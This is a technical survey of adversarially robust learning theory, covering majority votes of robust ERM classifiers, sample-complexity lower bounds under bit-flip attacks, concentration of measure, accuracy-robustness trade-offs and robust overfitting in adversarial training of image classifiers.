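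For the class with hidden errors, where $d=1$, counting the patterns in step 5 exactly lowers the limit from 60 to 48. With 1,000 training examples, the expected robust error is then at most 4.8% on any robustly realizable distribution. In the example with 3,000 points, every proper learner had an expected robust error of about 27%.

Markov's inequality would turn the bound on the expected error into one that holds with 95% confidence, but the bound would be 20 times larger. Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid this with a technique from earlier work on ordinary learning. They run binomial bagging on the first $t$ examples for every $t$ from about $m/4$ to $m-1$ and take a majority vote of the resulting predictors. A perturbation that fools this final vote fools at least half of the predictors, so the final robust error is at most twice their average robust error. This average is much more stable than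 the error of any single predictor, so a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ needs an added term of order $\log(1/\delta)/m$.

### Why a vote succeeds where one RERM classifier fails

Montasser explains the difference by the order of two operations. Let $f_S$ be the classifier that RERM returns on a random sample $S$ of $n$ examples. The attack on a single classifier succeeds with probability

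$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_S\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)}\mathbf 1[f_S(z)\ne y]\Big],$$

which can stay above a constant for every sample size. If the adversary has to choose $z$ before the sample is drawn, the probability becomes

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)}\Pr_S[f_S(z)\ne y]\Big],$$

which is of order $d/n$, up to a logarithmic factor. A vote of many RERM classifiers is wrong at $z$ only if at least half of them are wrong at that same $z$, so the smaller expression governs its robust error.

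In the hidden-error example with 1,000 training examples, a proper learner's classifier is vulnerable at about 548 of the 2,000 points in the distribution. RERM returns the same classifier from a new sample only if that sample contains none of those 548 points, which happens with probability about $10^{-139}$. No other classifier shares the original classifier's hidden errors.

Montasser's proof reduces the problem to ordinary learning. Suppose a fixed rule $\phi$ sends each input $x$ to one perturbation $\phi(x)\in U(x)$. The class has VC dimension at most $d$ on the perturbed inputs, and RERM fits all the perturbed training inputs, so ordinary VC theory bounds how often its classifiers err on perturbed inputs. The bound holds for every fixed rule, including the one that picks, for each input, the perturbation where RERM classifiers err most often across training samples. That rule counts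 as fixed because it depends on the data distribution but not on the particular training sample.

### Noisy data

When no classifier in the class has zero robust error, even the best one makes mistakes on the training sample, and RERM no longer fits every example it keeps. In this case, Hanneke and Shaeiri keep the scores and learn the cutoff, because rounding at 1/2 discards information about how close each vote was. For each $t$ between one third and two thirds of the sample, the learner computes a binomial-bagging score from the first $t$ examples, and it averages these scores. It uses the last third of the sample only to choose the cutoff with the lowest robust error.

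Choosing the cutoff is a threshold problem on a line. For an example labeled 0, only the highest score the adversary can reach matters, and for an example labeled 1, only the lowest.

The analysis compares the examples in a random subset with those left out. On the subset, robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) makes at most as many robust errors as the best classifier in the class. The difference between the errors outside and inside the subset is a sum of random signs at fixed witnesses. This is the ordinary Rademacher complexity, which is small for every class of finite VC dimension, whereas the adversarial version can stay at 1/2 however large the sample.

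### The number of RERM runs

Computing a vote of all $2^m$ classifiers is infeasible, but a random selection approximates it. By the definition of $d^*$, order $d^*+\log(1/\delta)$ randomly drawn voters are enough to estimate the full vote's score to within a constant such as 1/4 at every input simultaneously. Montasser's algorithm uses this many RERM runs. Each run draws a random length $t$ between $n/4$ and $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and then draws $t$ examples with replacement from the first $t$. The 2019 learner made order $n^d$ runs, and its boosting rounds had to run one after another. Bagging runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel.

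Montasser notes that in ordinary learning, a majority vote of three ERM classifiers is optimal, and he proves that no constant number of RERM calls is enough for adversarially robust learning. For every $d$ and every sample size, there are classes with $d^*=2^{d+1}-1$ on which a learner that makes at most $d^*-1$ RERM calls has a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. This holds for learners that know the class only through the classifiers RERM returns, however they combine them. For $d=10$, 2,046 calls can fail, whatever the sample size.

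The smallest case, $d=1$ and $d^*=3$, shows the mechanism. Suppose the learner has made two calls and received classifiers 1 and 2 from a very large class. The class contains a pair of inputs, P and Q, with these labels:

| Input | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | All other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The classifier with zero robust error is almost certainly among the others, because the class is so large that two calls are unlikely to return it. It labels P with 1 and Q with 0, but a learner with only classifiers 1 and 2 cannot tell P from Q. The inputs form many blocks, each with its own random arrangement of such pairs, so training examples from one block don't help in another. The adversary can move some inputs of true label 1 to P and some of true label 0 to Q, and the learner gets half of the moved inputs wrong on average. Any third classifier would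 break the tie, since the majority vote of the three is correct at both P and Q.

For linear classifiers, $d^*$ is about $d$, so order $d$ RERM calls are enough. For the hardest classes, the exponential factor that the 2019 bound placed on the number of examples turns out to apply to the number of RERM calls instead, and each call can require a lot of computation.

### How the Gaussian gap survives

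In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, robust learning still needs more examples than ordinary learning. In 10,000 dimensions, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The number needed for robust accuracy grows like the square root of the dimension, which is 100 here, up to a logarithmic factor. The distribution-free bound for linear classifiers grows like their VC dimension, which is 10,001. These formulas come from separate papers, none of which compares them, and the comparison ignores constants, the noise level and the attack radius.

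The three numbers are compatible because the distribution-free bound is an upper limit on the sample size required. The 2026 theorems prove that this limit is the same with and without an attack, but they don't determine how far below it a particular distribution lies. The Gaussian distribution is exceptionally easy for ordinary learning and only fairly easy for robust learning, so the attack multiplies the required sample size by 100 but still leaves it 100 times below the limit.

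With the noise and radius used earlier, the sample mean needed five examples to reach a robust error of 1% in 10,000 dimensions, while the upper bound is about a million, ignoring constant factors. In $10^{12}$ dimensions, the sample mean needed about 15,100 examples, and the upper bound is $10^{14}$. The upper bound applies even though Gaussian noise is unbounded and no linear classifier has zero robust error. In 10,000 dimensions, the true mean vector has a robust error of about $10^{-40}$, so the term with $R^*$ is negligible.

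The 2026 theorems show that robust learning in the realizable setting needs at most order $d/\varepsilon$ examples on any distribution. On the separated data of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, robust learning needs that many, while ordinary learning needs fewer. The theorems do not rule out a large gap between the two on a practitioner's own distribution, and Hanneke and Shaeiri cite the result of Schmidt and colleagues as establishing that robustness can require additional data.

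### Conditions on the guarantee

The learner outputs a vote, so a user must store and run every voter to classify one input. For some classes, such as the one with hidden errors, no proper learner succeeds. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that if a class has a finite projection number $k_p$, a proper robust learner can succeed in the realizable setting with order $(k_pd\log k_p+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples. The projection number is the smallest $k\ge2$ such that, for any collection of classifiers from the class, some member of the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a fraction $1/k$ of them dissent. It is 2 for thresholds, because a majority of thresholds is a threshold, and 3 for intervals (including the empty one).

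The theorems also assume exact RERM. Step 4 of the counting argument relies on the classifier being correct at every perturbation of every training example. Adversarial training guarantees this only at the perturbations its search finds, so a network can have a robust training error near zero and still be wrong at a witness. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote of adversarially trained networks would generalize better than a single one.

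The bounds are of limited use for large models because $d$ can be large. For a class with $d$ equal to one million, the leave-one-out bound $60d/(m+1)$ drops below 1 only after 60 million examples, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The constant 60 is probably loose, but even with a constant of 1, the bound would drop below 1 only after a million examples.

The guarantee is relative to $R^*$, the lowest robust error in the class, so if $R^*$ is 40%, the theorem does not guarantee a robust error below 40%.

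## Can a task leave every classifier vulnerable, however much data there is?

The 2026 guarantees hold only under the constant-in-the-ball definition. The exact-in-the-ball definition instead uses the true label of each perturbed input. Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under this definition, an adversary who can flip a single bit makes distribution-free learning impossible for every non-trivial class. A class is trivial if it contains only one rule, or two rules that differ on every input.

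### Rules that agree on all the data

Suppose inputs are strings of bits and the true label is the value of one particular bit, which the learner has to identify. In the distribution that Gourdeau and colleagues use, bits 1 and 2 are always equal and the other bits are fair coin tosses. The rules "copy bit 1" and "copy bit 2" then give the same label to every input the learner will ever see. Either rule has zero ordinary error, so ordinary learning is easy.

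An adversary who flips bit 1 produces an input on which the two rules disagree. Any classifier contradicts at least one of the rules there, so its robust errors against the two rules add up to at least 1. One of these errors is therefore at least 1/2, and more data cannot help because the rules agree on every training example.

The proof for all non-trivial classes makes the distinguishing examples very rare instead of impossible. It uses two rules that agree on an input $z$ but disagree after one bit of $z$ is flipped. In the data, each bit that the rules depend on differs from the corresponding bit of $z$ with a tiny probability $\eta$. With two such bits and $\eta=10^{-9}$, a million examples all match $z$ on them with probability 99.8%. Several billion examples would distinguish the rules, so this theorem rules out only sample sizes that grow polynomially with the number of bits $n$.

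This is consistent with the result that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable under the constant-in-the-ball definition. In the example with two equal bits, every rule that copies one bit has a constant-in-the-ball error of 100%, because the adversary can flip that bit. A learner that matches the best rule in the class therefore meets the definition even though its error is 100%. If bit 3 also always equals bits 1 and 2, a majority vote of the three has a constant-in-the-ball error of zero against one flip. Its exact-in-the-ball error is 100% if the truth is any one of the three bits, because the adversary can change the true label without changing the vote.

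### Monotone conjunctions

The distributions in these proofs are contrived, so Gourdeau and colleagues also study inputs of $n$ uniformly random bits. They consider monotone conjunctions, which output 1 exactly when every bit in some chosen set is 1, and an adversary that can flip up to $\rho$ bits. Some learner can succeed with polynomially many examples if $\rho$ is of order $\log n$, but none can if $\rho$ grows faster.

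To see why learning fails, suppose an adversary can flip $\rho=10$ bits and the true rule is one of two conjunctions on separate sets of 20 bits. A random input satisfies either one with a probability of about one in a million. With probability at least one half, a sample of 363,000 examples contains only the label 0, and the learner can't tell which rule produced it. But 59% of inputs have at least ten 1s among the 20 bits of a given conjunction, so ten flips are enough to satisfy that conjunction and leave the other unsatisfied. The learner's expected robust error is therefore at least about 15% for one of the two rules, although always answering 0 has an ordinary error of about one in a million.

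Each additional flip lets the adversary exploit conjunctions that are two bits longer, which an input satisfies a quarter as often. With 20 flips, the same argument shows that 380 billion examples are not enough. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) extend this argument to a lower bound of $2^{\kappa\rho}$ examples against $\rho$ flips, for any $\kappa<2$ and large enough $n$, in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*. The bound also applies to every larger class, including linear classifiers. For $\log_2 n$ flips, the bound is close to $n^2$, whereas ordinary learning of conjunctions needs a number of examples proportional to $n$.

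The learner that succeeds against order $\log n$ flips is the standard one. It starts with the conjunction of all $n$ bits and drops every bit that is 0 in some example labeled 1. It never drops a bit that belongs to the true conjunction, so it can only err on inputs whose true label is 1. There are two cases:

- If the true conjunction is short, examples labeled 1 are common enough that a polynomial sample removes every superfluous bit. The learner then returns the truth itself.
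- If the true conjunction is long, the learner may never see the label 1, but the adversary can rarely produce such an input either. With 60 bits in the conjunction, a random input has about 30 zeros among them, and ten flips can satisfy it for only about 1 input in 12 million.

The 2022 paper extends this to decision lists, which check a series of short conjunctions in order and give the label attached to the first one that holds. The sample size is polynomial, but of very high degree. For conjunctions of up to two bits and uniform inputs, the formula gives an exponent of 16,384 on $1/\varepsilon$, before constants. It is not known whether every class that is learnable from a reasonable number of examples remains so when an adversary can flip $\log n$ bits of uniformly distributed inputs, but no class studied so far is a counterexample.

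Gourdeau proves that learning conjunctions still takes order $2^\rho$ queries if the learner may ask for the labels of inputs near its training examples. With a stronger kind of query, the learner submits a classifier, finds out whether it matches the truth everywhere within a given distance of a training example, and gets a counterexample if it does not. These queries make distribution-free robust learning possible for many classes if that distance equals the adversary's reach, but learning conjunctions remains impossible if it is smaller.

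### Small error regions in high dimension

These lower bounds come from uncertainty about the truth, but a different argument applies to a classifier that is already nearly perfect. A classifier's error region is the set of inputs it mislabels, and its exact-in-the-ball error is the probability that an input lies within the adversary's reach of that region. A distribution is concentrated if any set containing half of the probability covers nearly all of it when expanded by a modest distance. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) prove that most inputs lie close to the error region whenever the input distribution is concentrated.

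Take inputs of $n=10{,}000$ uniformly random bits and any classifier with an ordinary error of 1%. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard bound on functions of independent variables, gives the distance:

1. Let $f(x)$ be the number of flips that take $x$ into the error region. Flipping one bit changes $f$ by at most 1.
2. For such a function, McDiarmid's inequality limits the probability of falling $t$ or more below the average to $e^{-2t^2/n}$. The same limit applies to exceeding the average by $t$ or more.
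3. Inside the error region $f=0$, which is below the average $a$ by $a$ itself. This region has probability 1%, so $0.01\le e^{-2a^2/n}$, and $a$ is at most 151.7.
4. With $t=58.9$ the limit is one half. At least half of all inputs therefore lie within $151.7+58.9=210.6$ flips of the error region.

An adversary who can flip 211 bits, about 2% of the input, thus raises the error from 1% to at least 50%. The argument uses only the classifier's ordinary error. Diochnos and colleagues obtain a sharper figure of 117 flips from an isoperimetric inequality, which identifies the sets of inputs that grow most slowly as more flips are allowed. One such set contains every input with at least 5,117 ones. A classifier that errs only on this set has an ordinary error of about 1%, and a typical input with 5,000 ones is 117 flips away from it. Flipping 117 bits at random would leave the error at 1%, because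 the altered inputs would still be uniformly random.

More data reduces the ordinary error, but the guaranteed distance grows very slowly:

| Ordinary error | Flips that reach at least half of all inputs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 211 |
| 0.01% | 274 |
| One in a million | 322 |
| $10^{-17}$ | 502 |

If the ordinary error is inversely proportional to the sample size, going from the top row to the third takes 10,000 times as many examples. Resisting changes to 5% of the bits requires an error of about $10^{-17}$. The theorem does not apply to the true rule, which has no error region. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), which studies telling two concentric spheres apart, concludes that such results do not rule out defense but make it depend on better generalization.

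Mahloujifar and colleagues cover spheres, Gaussian distributions and every distribution with independent coordinates. With independent coordinates, changing order $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ coordinates is enough to cause an error. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find suitable changes in polynomial time on such distributions, unless the ordinary error is negligibly small.

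### Whether real data concentrate

The pixels of a photograph are far from independent. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether image data are concentrated, and Diochnos and colleagues state that their results do not cover images or voice recordings.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, allow any distribution with a density on the cube of images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They use the constant-in-the-ball definition. Suppose a classifier assigns a class to at most half of the cube, and $V$ is the highest density of that class relative to the uniform distribution. Then an input from the class is misclassified, or lies within Euclidean distance $r$ of an input with a different predicted label, with probability at least

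$$1-V\,\frac{e^{-2\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}.$$

For a class spread evenly over half of the cube, $V=2$, and at $r=1$ the bound is 99.94%. This radius is small, since opposite corners of the cube of CIFAR-10 images are 55 apart. Real classes occupy a much smaller part of the cube. If one could guess each of the 3,072 coordinates to within a tenth from the others, a class would fill about $10^{-3072}$ of the volume. The bound would then be vacuous until $r$ reached about 33, while an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 8/255 moves an image by at most 1.7 in $\ell_2$ distance. The formula is the same for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so at radius 8/255 the bound is vacuous even for $V=2$. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data distribution, not the dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability.

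A trained classifier can also provide evidence about how concentrated a distribution is. By the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues, if a classifier's robust error stays below one half, the distribution is not concentrated enough at that radius to turn the classifier's ordinary error into a robust error of one half. The MNIST networks of Schmidt and colleagues had about 90% robust accuracy, which is evidence against strong concentration of handwritten digits at the radius tested, but not proof, because a stronger attack might find more errors. *Adversarial Spheres* also finds room for more robustness on MNIST at the error rates of its time. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues had a robust error above one half, which could be due to concentration or to poor training.

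Isoperimetric inequalities can also apply to the network instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any constant depth. The result covers untrained networks, so it does not show what training can achieve.

### The lowest attainable robust error

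Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, even a learner that knows the distribution exactly may be unable to avoid errors. If the perturbation sets of two inputs with opposite labels overlap, the adversary can move both to the same point. Any classifier gets one of them wrong there. Finding the lowest possible robust error therefore amounts to pairing up as many such inputs as possible. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) use optimal transport, the theory of matching one distribution to another at the lowest cost, to bound robust error in this way. For two equally likely classes with distributions $P_0$ and $P_1$, the lowest robust error is

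$$\frac12\,\sup_{\pi}\ \Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[\,U(x)\cap U(x')\neq\emptyset\,\big],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing inputs from $P_0$ with inputs from $P_1$.

In the threshold task with no gap between the classes and $r=0.05$, one can pair each input between 0.4 and 0.5 with the input 0.1 to its right, which has the opposite label. An adversary can move both inputs to their midpoint, so every classifier errs on at least one input of each pair. The lowest robust error over all classifiers, not just thresholds, is therefore 0.10. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) calls a classifier that attains the minimum an adversarial Bayes classifier. There can be more than one, as in the threshold task.

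On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained 19-layer network of Xiao and colleagues had a robust training error of 0.02% at radius 8/255, or about 10 of 50,000 images. This gives a rough upper limit on how many training images have perturbation sets that overlap with those of another class. Unless the attack missed many errors, there are very few. New images could include more such overlaps, because the training set is a sparse sample of the distribution.

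### Accuracy against robustness

The classifier with the lowest robust error may have a higher ordinary error than the classifier with the lowest ordinary error. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example. Labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and one coordinate equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Many other coordinates each carry a little information about the label. Suppose there are 400 of them, each normal with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.15 times the label. The sign of their sum matches the label 99.87% of the time.

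An $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.3 moves the mean of each weak coordinate from 0.15 to $-0.15$, so a classifier that uses the sum of these coordinates is wrong 99.87% of the time. The attack cannot change the sign of the strong coordinate, so a classifier that uses only this coordinate is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No classifier can have both high ordinary accuracy and high robust accuracy on this task. After the attack, an input of class $+1$ whose strong coordinate is $+1$ looks exactly like an ordinary input of class $-1$ whose strong coordinate is wrong. A classifier with high ordinary accuracy must usually predict $-1$ for these ordinary inputs, so it makes the same prediction for the attacked inputs, which are 19 times as common. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 times its ordinary error, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19%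 robust accuracy, whatever the sample size.

One objection is that the constant-in-the-ball definition still requires the old answer even though the attack in this example reverses most of the evidence about the label. Gourdeau describes an alternative by Pang and colleagues (2022), who compare the classifier's output on a perturbed input with the true label probabilities at that same input. Under this definition, the true probabilities have zero robust loss, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust.

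The other objection is that the example depends on overlapping perturbation sets. If inputs of different classes are always more than $2r$ apart, some classifier has zero ordinary error and zero robust error. A loss of accuracy under adversarial training would then come from the training method, the network or the amount of data. The VGG results fit this explanation better than an unavoidable trade-off. Adversarial training more than doubled the ordinary test error, but the network still classified almost every training image correctly, even under attack.

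## Why does adversarial training overfit?

Adversarially trained networks are often most robust partway through training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that beyond a certain point, further training keeps lowering the robust training error but raises the robust test error, which they called robust overfitting. Networks trained without adversarial examples rarely behave this way, so practitioners train them for as long as they can.

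### What late training costs

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the learning rate (the size of each weight update) dropped after 100 and 150 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. The robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first drop and then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. Rice and colleagues saw the same pattern on three other datasets, here under $\ell_\infty$ attacks:

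| Dataset | Radius | Lowest robust test error | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet results come from continuing to train public models that were already robust. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, the increase was between 1.2 and 5.7 points on the three smaller datasets and 31.8 points on ImageNet. All these figures come from projected gradient descent attacks and may be underestimates.

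Early stopping means keeping the weights from the best point in training. Finding the lowest errors in the table required looking at the test set, but a practitioner can choose the stopping point using held-out training images instead. With 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images and a smaller network, early stopping gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best checkpoint. Early stopping also matched most of the progress reported for newer training methods. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4%, while plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same architecture and under the same attack.

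Adversarial training still overfits. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a popular set of training tricks. Its robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108 and then declined.

### Unstable updates

One explanation uses algorithmic stability. Suppose the same algorithm runs on two training sets that differ in a single example. If the two resulting networks have nearly the same loss on every input, the expected loss on fresh data is close to the training loss.

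Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights on one example at a time. Take two runs on datasets of $m$ examples that differ in only one example. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small, the runs never move further apart when they update on the same example. They can move apart only when they update on the example that differs, which happens about once in $m$ steps, so the gap between their weights after $T$ steps is at most of order $T/m$.

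The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so two nearly identical networks can receive quite different updates from the same example. For a linear score with a single weight $w$ and an attack radius of 0.1, the attack lowers the margin by $0.1|w|$, which pulls a positive weight down and a negative weight up. If the two networks have weights $0.001$ and $-0.001$, a step of size 0.1 takes them to $-0.009$ and $0.009$, ignoring the part of the update they share. The distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018.

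Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, add up these small separations. For a convex loss, they bound the expected robust generalization gap, measured in loss, by

$$L\Big(2L_z r+\frac{2L}{m}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the step size, $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $L_z$ limits how fast the gradient changes when the input moves. The term with $r$ grows with training and does not shrink with the sample size. With $r=8/255$, $m=50{,}000$ and $L_z=L$, it is about 1,570 times the other term. Balancing the bound against the optimization error gives a best stopping time, which halves when the radius quadruples.

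In 2021, Xing, Song and Cheng applied a general bound for non-smooth losses to adversarial training. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that this bound does not depend on the perturbation radius, so it cannot explain why small radii cause little overfitting. When Xiao and colleagues trained with a fixed learning rate and radii from 2/255 to 10/255, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii, as their own bound suggests. TRADES also has a non-smooth loss, as *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) notes, and it overfits too. Its robust test error rose from 44.1% to 50.6% in the reproduction by Rice and colleagues.

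Training on random perturbations instead of the worst one should avoid much of the instability. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models and found that methods aimed at random perturbations had a smaller generalization error than adversarial training but were less robust to worst-case attacks.

The bound fits the timing of robust overfitting less well. In the usual schedule, the learning rate is 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50, so the sums of step sizes in the three phases are proportional to 10, 0.5 and 0.05. About 95% of the bound has accumulated before the first drop in the learning rate, yet the robust test error rises only after it. The bound can still be correct as an upper bound, but it does not predict when overfitting starts. The matching lower bound is also limited evidence, because it concerns the distance between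 the weights of two runs on specially constructed losses, not the test error of a network.

### Memorizing the neighborhood of each image

A network can have zero robust training error without having learned a robust rule. Suppose we start with a classifier that is accurate on ordinary images but easy to attack, and change it only within the attack radius of each training image, so that it gives that image's label there. Its robust training error is now zero. But fresh images almost never fall in these small regions, so its ordinary test error barely changes and attacks on fresh images work as well as before.

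*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) proves that when the classes are separated by more than twice the radius, a ReLU network can add the patches with on the order of $mD$ extra weights, up to logarithmic factors, where $D$ is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, $mD$ is about 154 million. For some distributions, a network that is robust on fresh data needs exponentially many weights in $D$, so the patched classifier can be far smaller. This is a worst-case comparison and does not show that photographs are such a distribution.

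In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested whether real networks can memorize in this way by training them on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, which leave no rule to learn. TRADES still reached almost 100% robust training accuracy at radius 8/255. Plain adversarial training failed to converge, and they traced this to the same sudden changes in the gradient that appear in the stability argument. It converged when they started with ordinary training and phased in the attack.

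That a network can memorize does not mean that it will when there is something to learn. Li and Li address this with a simplified image model, in which one patch contains the signal (a fixed vector times the label) and all other patches contain random noise. They follow a two-layer convolutional network through adversarial training:

1. The network first picks up the signal quickly, until it classifies unperturbed images correctly.
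2. The attacker, however, can remove nearly all of the signal from each training image. The network raises its responses to a power, such as the cube, so if a tenth of the signal remains, it contributes only a thousandth as much to the output. Learning of the signal then almost stops.
3. The network lowers its remaining loss by memorizing the noise patches of individual training images, which the attacker in this model cannot change.

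The final network has near-zero ordinary test error and near-zero robust training error, but its robust test error is at least about one half. In a simulation with 20 training examples, robust accuracy was 100% on training data and 17.5% on test data, while ordinary test accuracy was 98.5%.

The simulation is weak evidence for the mechanism because it sets the attack radius equal to the length of the signal. The attacker can then erase the signal, so no classifier could exceed 50% robust accuracy on fresh data. The theorem uses a slightly smaller radius, for which a robust rule exists. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can alter only the signal during training, whereas a real attacker can alter every pixel.

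### Hard images and doubtful labels

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to training images that are hard to fit under attack. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by their average loss under attack throughout training, then trained new networks on subsets of 10,000 images. The easiest subset caused no robust overfitting, a random subset caused some, and the hardest caused the most. Some of the hardest images were ambiguous or wrongly labeled. When a network trained on the full dataset, it fitted the easy images first, and its robust test error rose while it was fitting the hard ones.

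Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, found a result that seems to contradict this. Just before overfitting would start, they removed images with a large loss, and the network overfitted anyway. When they instead removed images with a small loss, the network did not overfit. Most of the harm came from images whose loss had become small only after the learning rate dropped.

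The two studies measure difficulty differently, which may resolve part of the conflict. An image with a high average loss over all of training can still have a small loss near the end, once the network has fitted it. Both results are consistent with robust overfitting occurring while the network finishes fitting images that previously had a high loss. But the result of Yu and colleagues rules out the simpler claim that robust overfitting requires the images with the largest loss at that moment.

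Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, suggest that the attack makes labels unreliable. A perturbed image of a cat may look slightly less like a cat, but adversarial training still labels it "cat" with full certainty. If each perturbed image belonged to its original class with 90% probability, the training set would in effect have 10% wrong labels. Their theorem gives a lower bound on this noise. The bound increases with the ambiguity of the original images and, when the perturbation radius is small, with the radius.

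One useful experiment separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the worst-case search. An adversarially trained network was used to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, and a new network was then trained in the ordinary way on the fixed result. At radius 16/255 the new network clearly overfitted. Random Gaussian noise did not cause overfitting, even at radius 80/255. Ordinary training involves no search for a worst perturbation, so the instability of adversarial training's updates cannot be the only cause of overfitting.

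The label-noise account also predicts double descent, a pattern seen in ordinary deep learning where test error rises and then falls again. With a fixed learning rate, the robust test error of a larger network did fall again after 1,000 epochs. The stability bound only grows with training time, so it does not predict this later drop. Rice and colleagues concluded that longer training always hurts, but they trained for at most a few hundred epochs. The weak point of the label-noise account is its assumption that a tiny perturbation changes the true label probabilities, which is hard to verify for photographs.

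### Features that classes share

A wheel helps a network distinguish a car from a frog, but it also raises the score for "truck" because trucks have wheels too, and an attacker can exploit that. Wei and colleagues propose that the network uses such shared features early in training and abandons them later, when it can reduce the robust training loss further only by lowering the score of every wrong class.

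To test this, they measured how much each internal feature contributes to a class's score on attacked images, and compared these contributions between classes. The overlap between classes increased until the most robust checkpoint and had fallen sharply by the end of training. It fell more at larger perturbation radii. They found the same pattern across several datasets, architectures and kinds of attack.

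This evidence is mostly correlational, since a network that memorizes individual images would also stop relying on shared features. Soft labels, which spread some probability over the other classes, keep the shared features in use and reduce overfitting, but they would also help if the real problem were overconfident labels. The dependence on radius does not distinguish the accounts either, because all of them predict that robust overfitting gets worse as the attack gets stronger.

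### When a perfect fit does no harm

Overfitting is called benign when a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on fresh data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove that this can happen under attack. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much weight each patch gets. Their simplified two-layer version learns images with one signal patch of length $\|\mu\|$ and several noise patches, and the attacker may move each patch by a distance of up to $r$. Let $s$ be the length of the signal divided by the typical length of a noise patch. The robust training loss approaches zero in two situations:

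- If $ms^2$ is at least a constant and $r$ is small compared with $\|\mu\|$, by a logarithmic factor, attention learns to find the signal.
- If $ms^2$ is larger, by a factor of one over the target training loss, $r$ may be as large as a constant fraction of $\|\mu\|$. Attention then stays nearly uniform, and the transformer behaves like a linear model.

In both situations the robust test error is at most

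$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,s^2\Big(1-\frac{r}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a patch and $C$ is a constant. Suppose $C\,d\,s^2=20$, which makes the ordinary error negligible. If the attacker can remove half the signal, the bound is 0.7%. If the attacker can remove 90% of it, the bound is 82% and is useless.

This accounts for much of the difference from Li and Li's result, since their images also have a strong signal compared with the noise. Li and Li's radius is so close to the signal's length that the factor $(1-r/\|\mu\|)^2$ cancels the benefit of a high dimension. The networks also differ, so the radius may not explain all of the difference.

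The theorem for transformers also requires a very high dimension $d$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $d$ must exceed the fourth power of the number of training images, which is $10^8$ for 100 images, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 coordinates.

Zhang and colleagues review earlier work that found benign overfitting under moderate attacks in linear classifiers and two-layer networks. They also cite a contrary 2024 result, in which regression models that fit noisy data became more vulnerable. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, on another kind of structured data, adversarial training leads a two-layer network to a robust solution, while ordinary training does not. The closest practical counterparts are training on the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images and training at small perturbation radii, neither of which produced robust overfitting.

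### Remedies during training

Rice and colleagues compared early stopping with standard ways of preventing overfitting, using an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255:

| Method | Lowest robust test error | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty on weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty on weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
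| Cutout (hiding part of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 46.3% | 49.1% |

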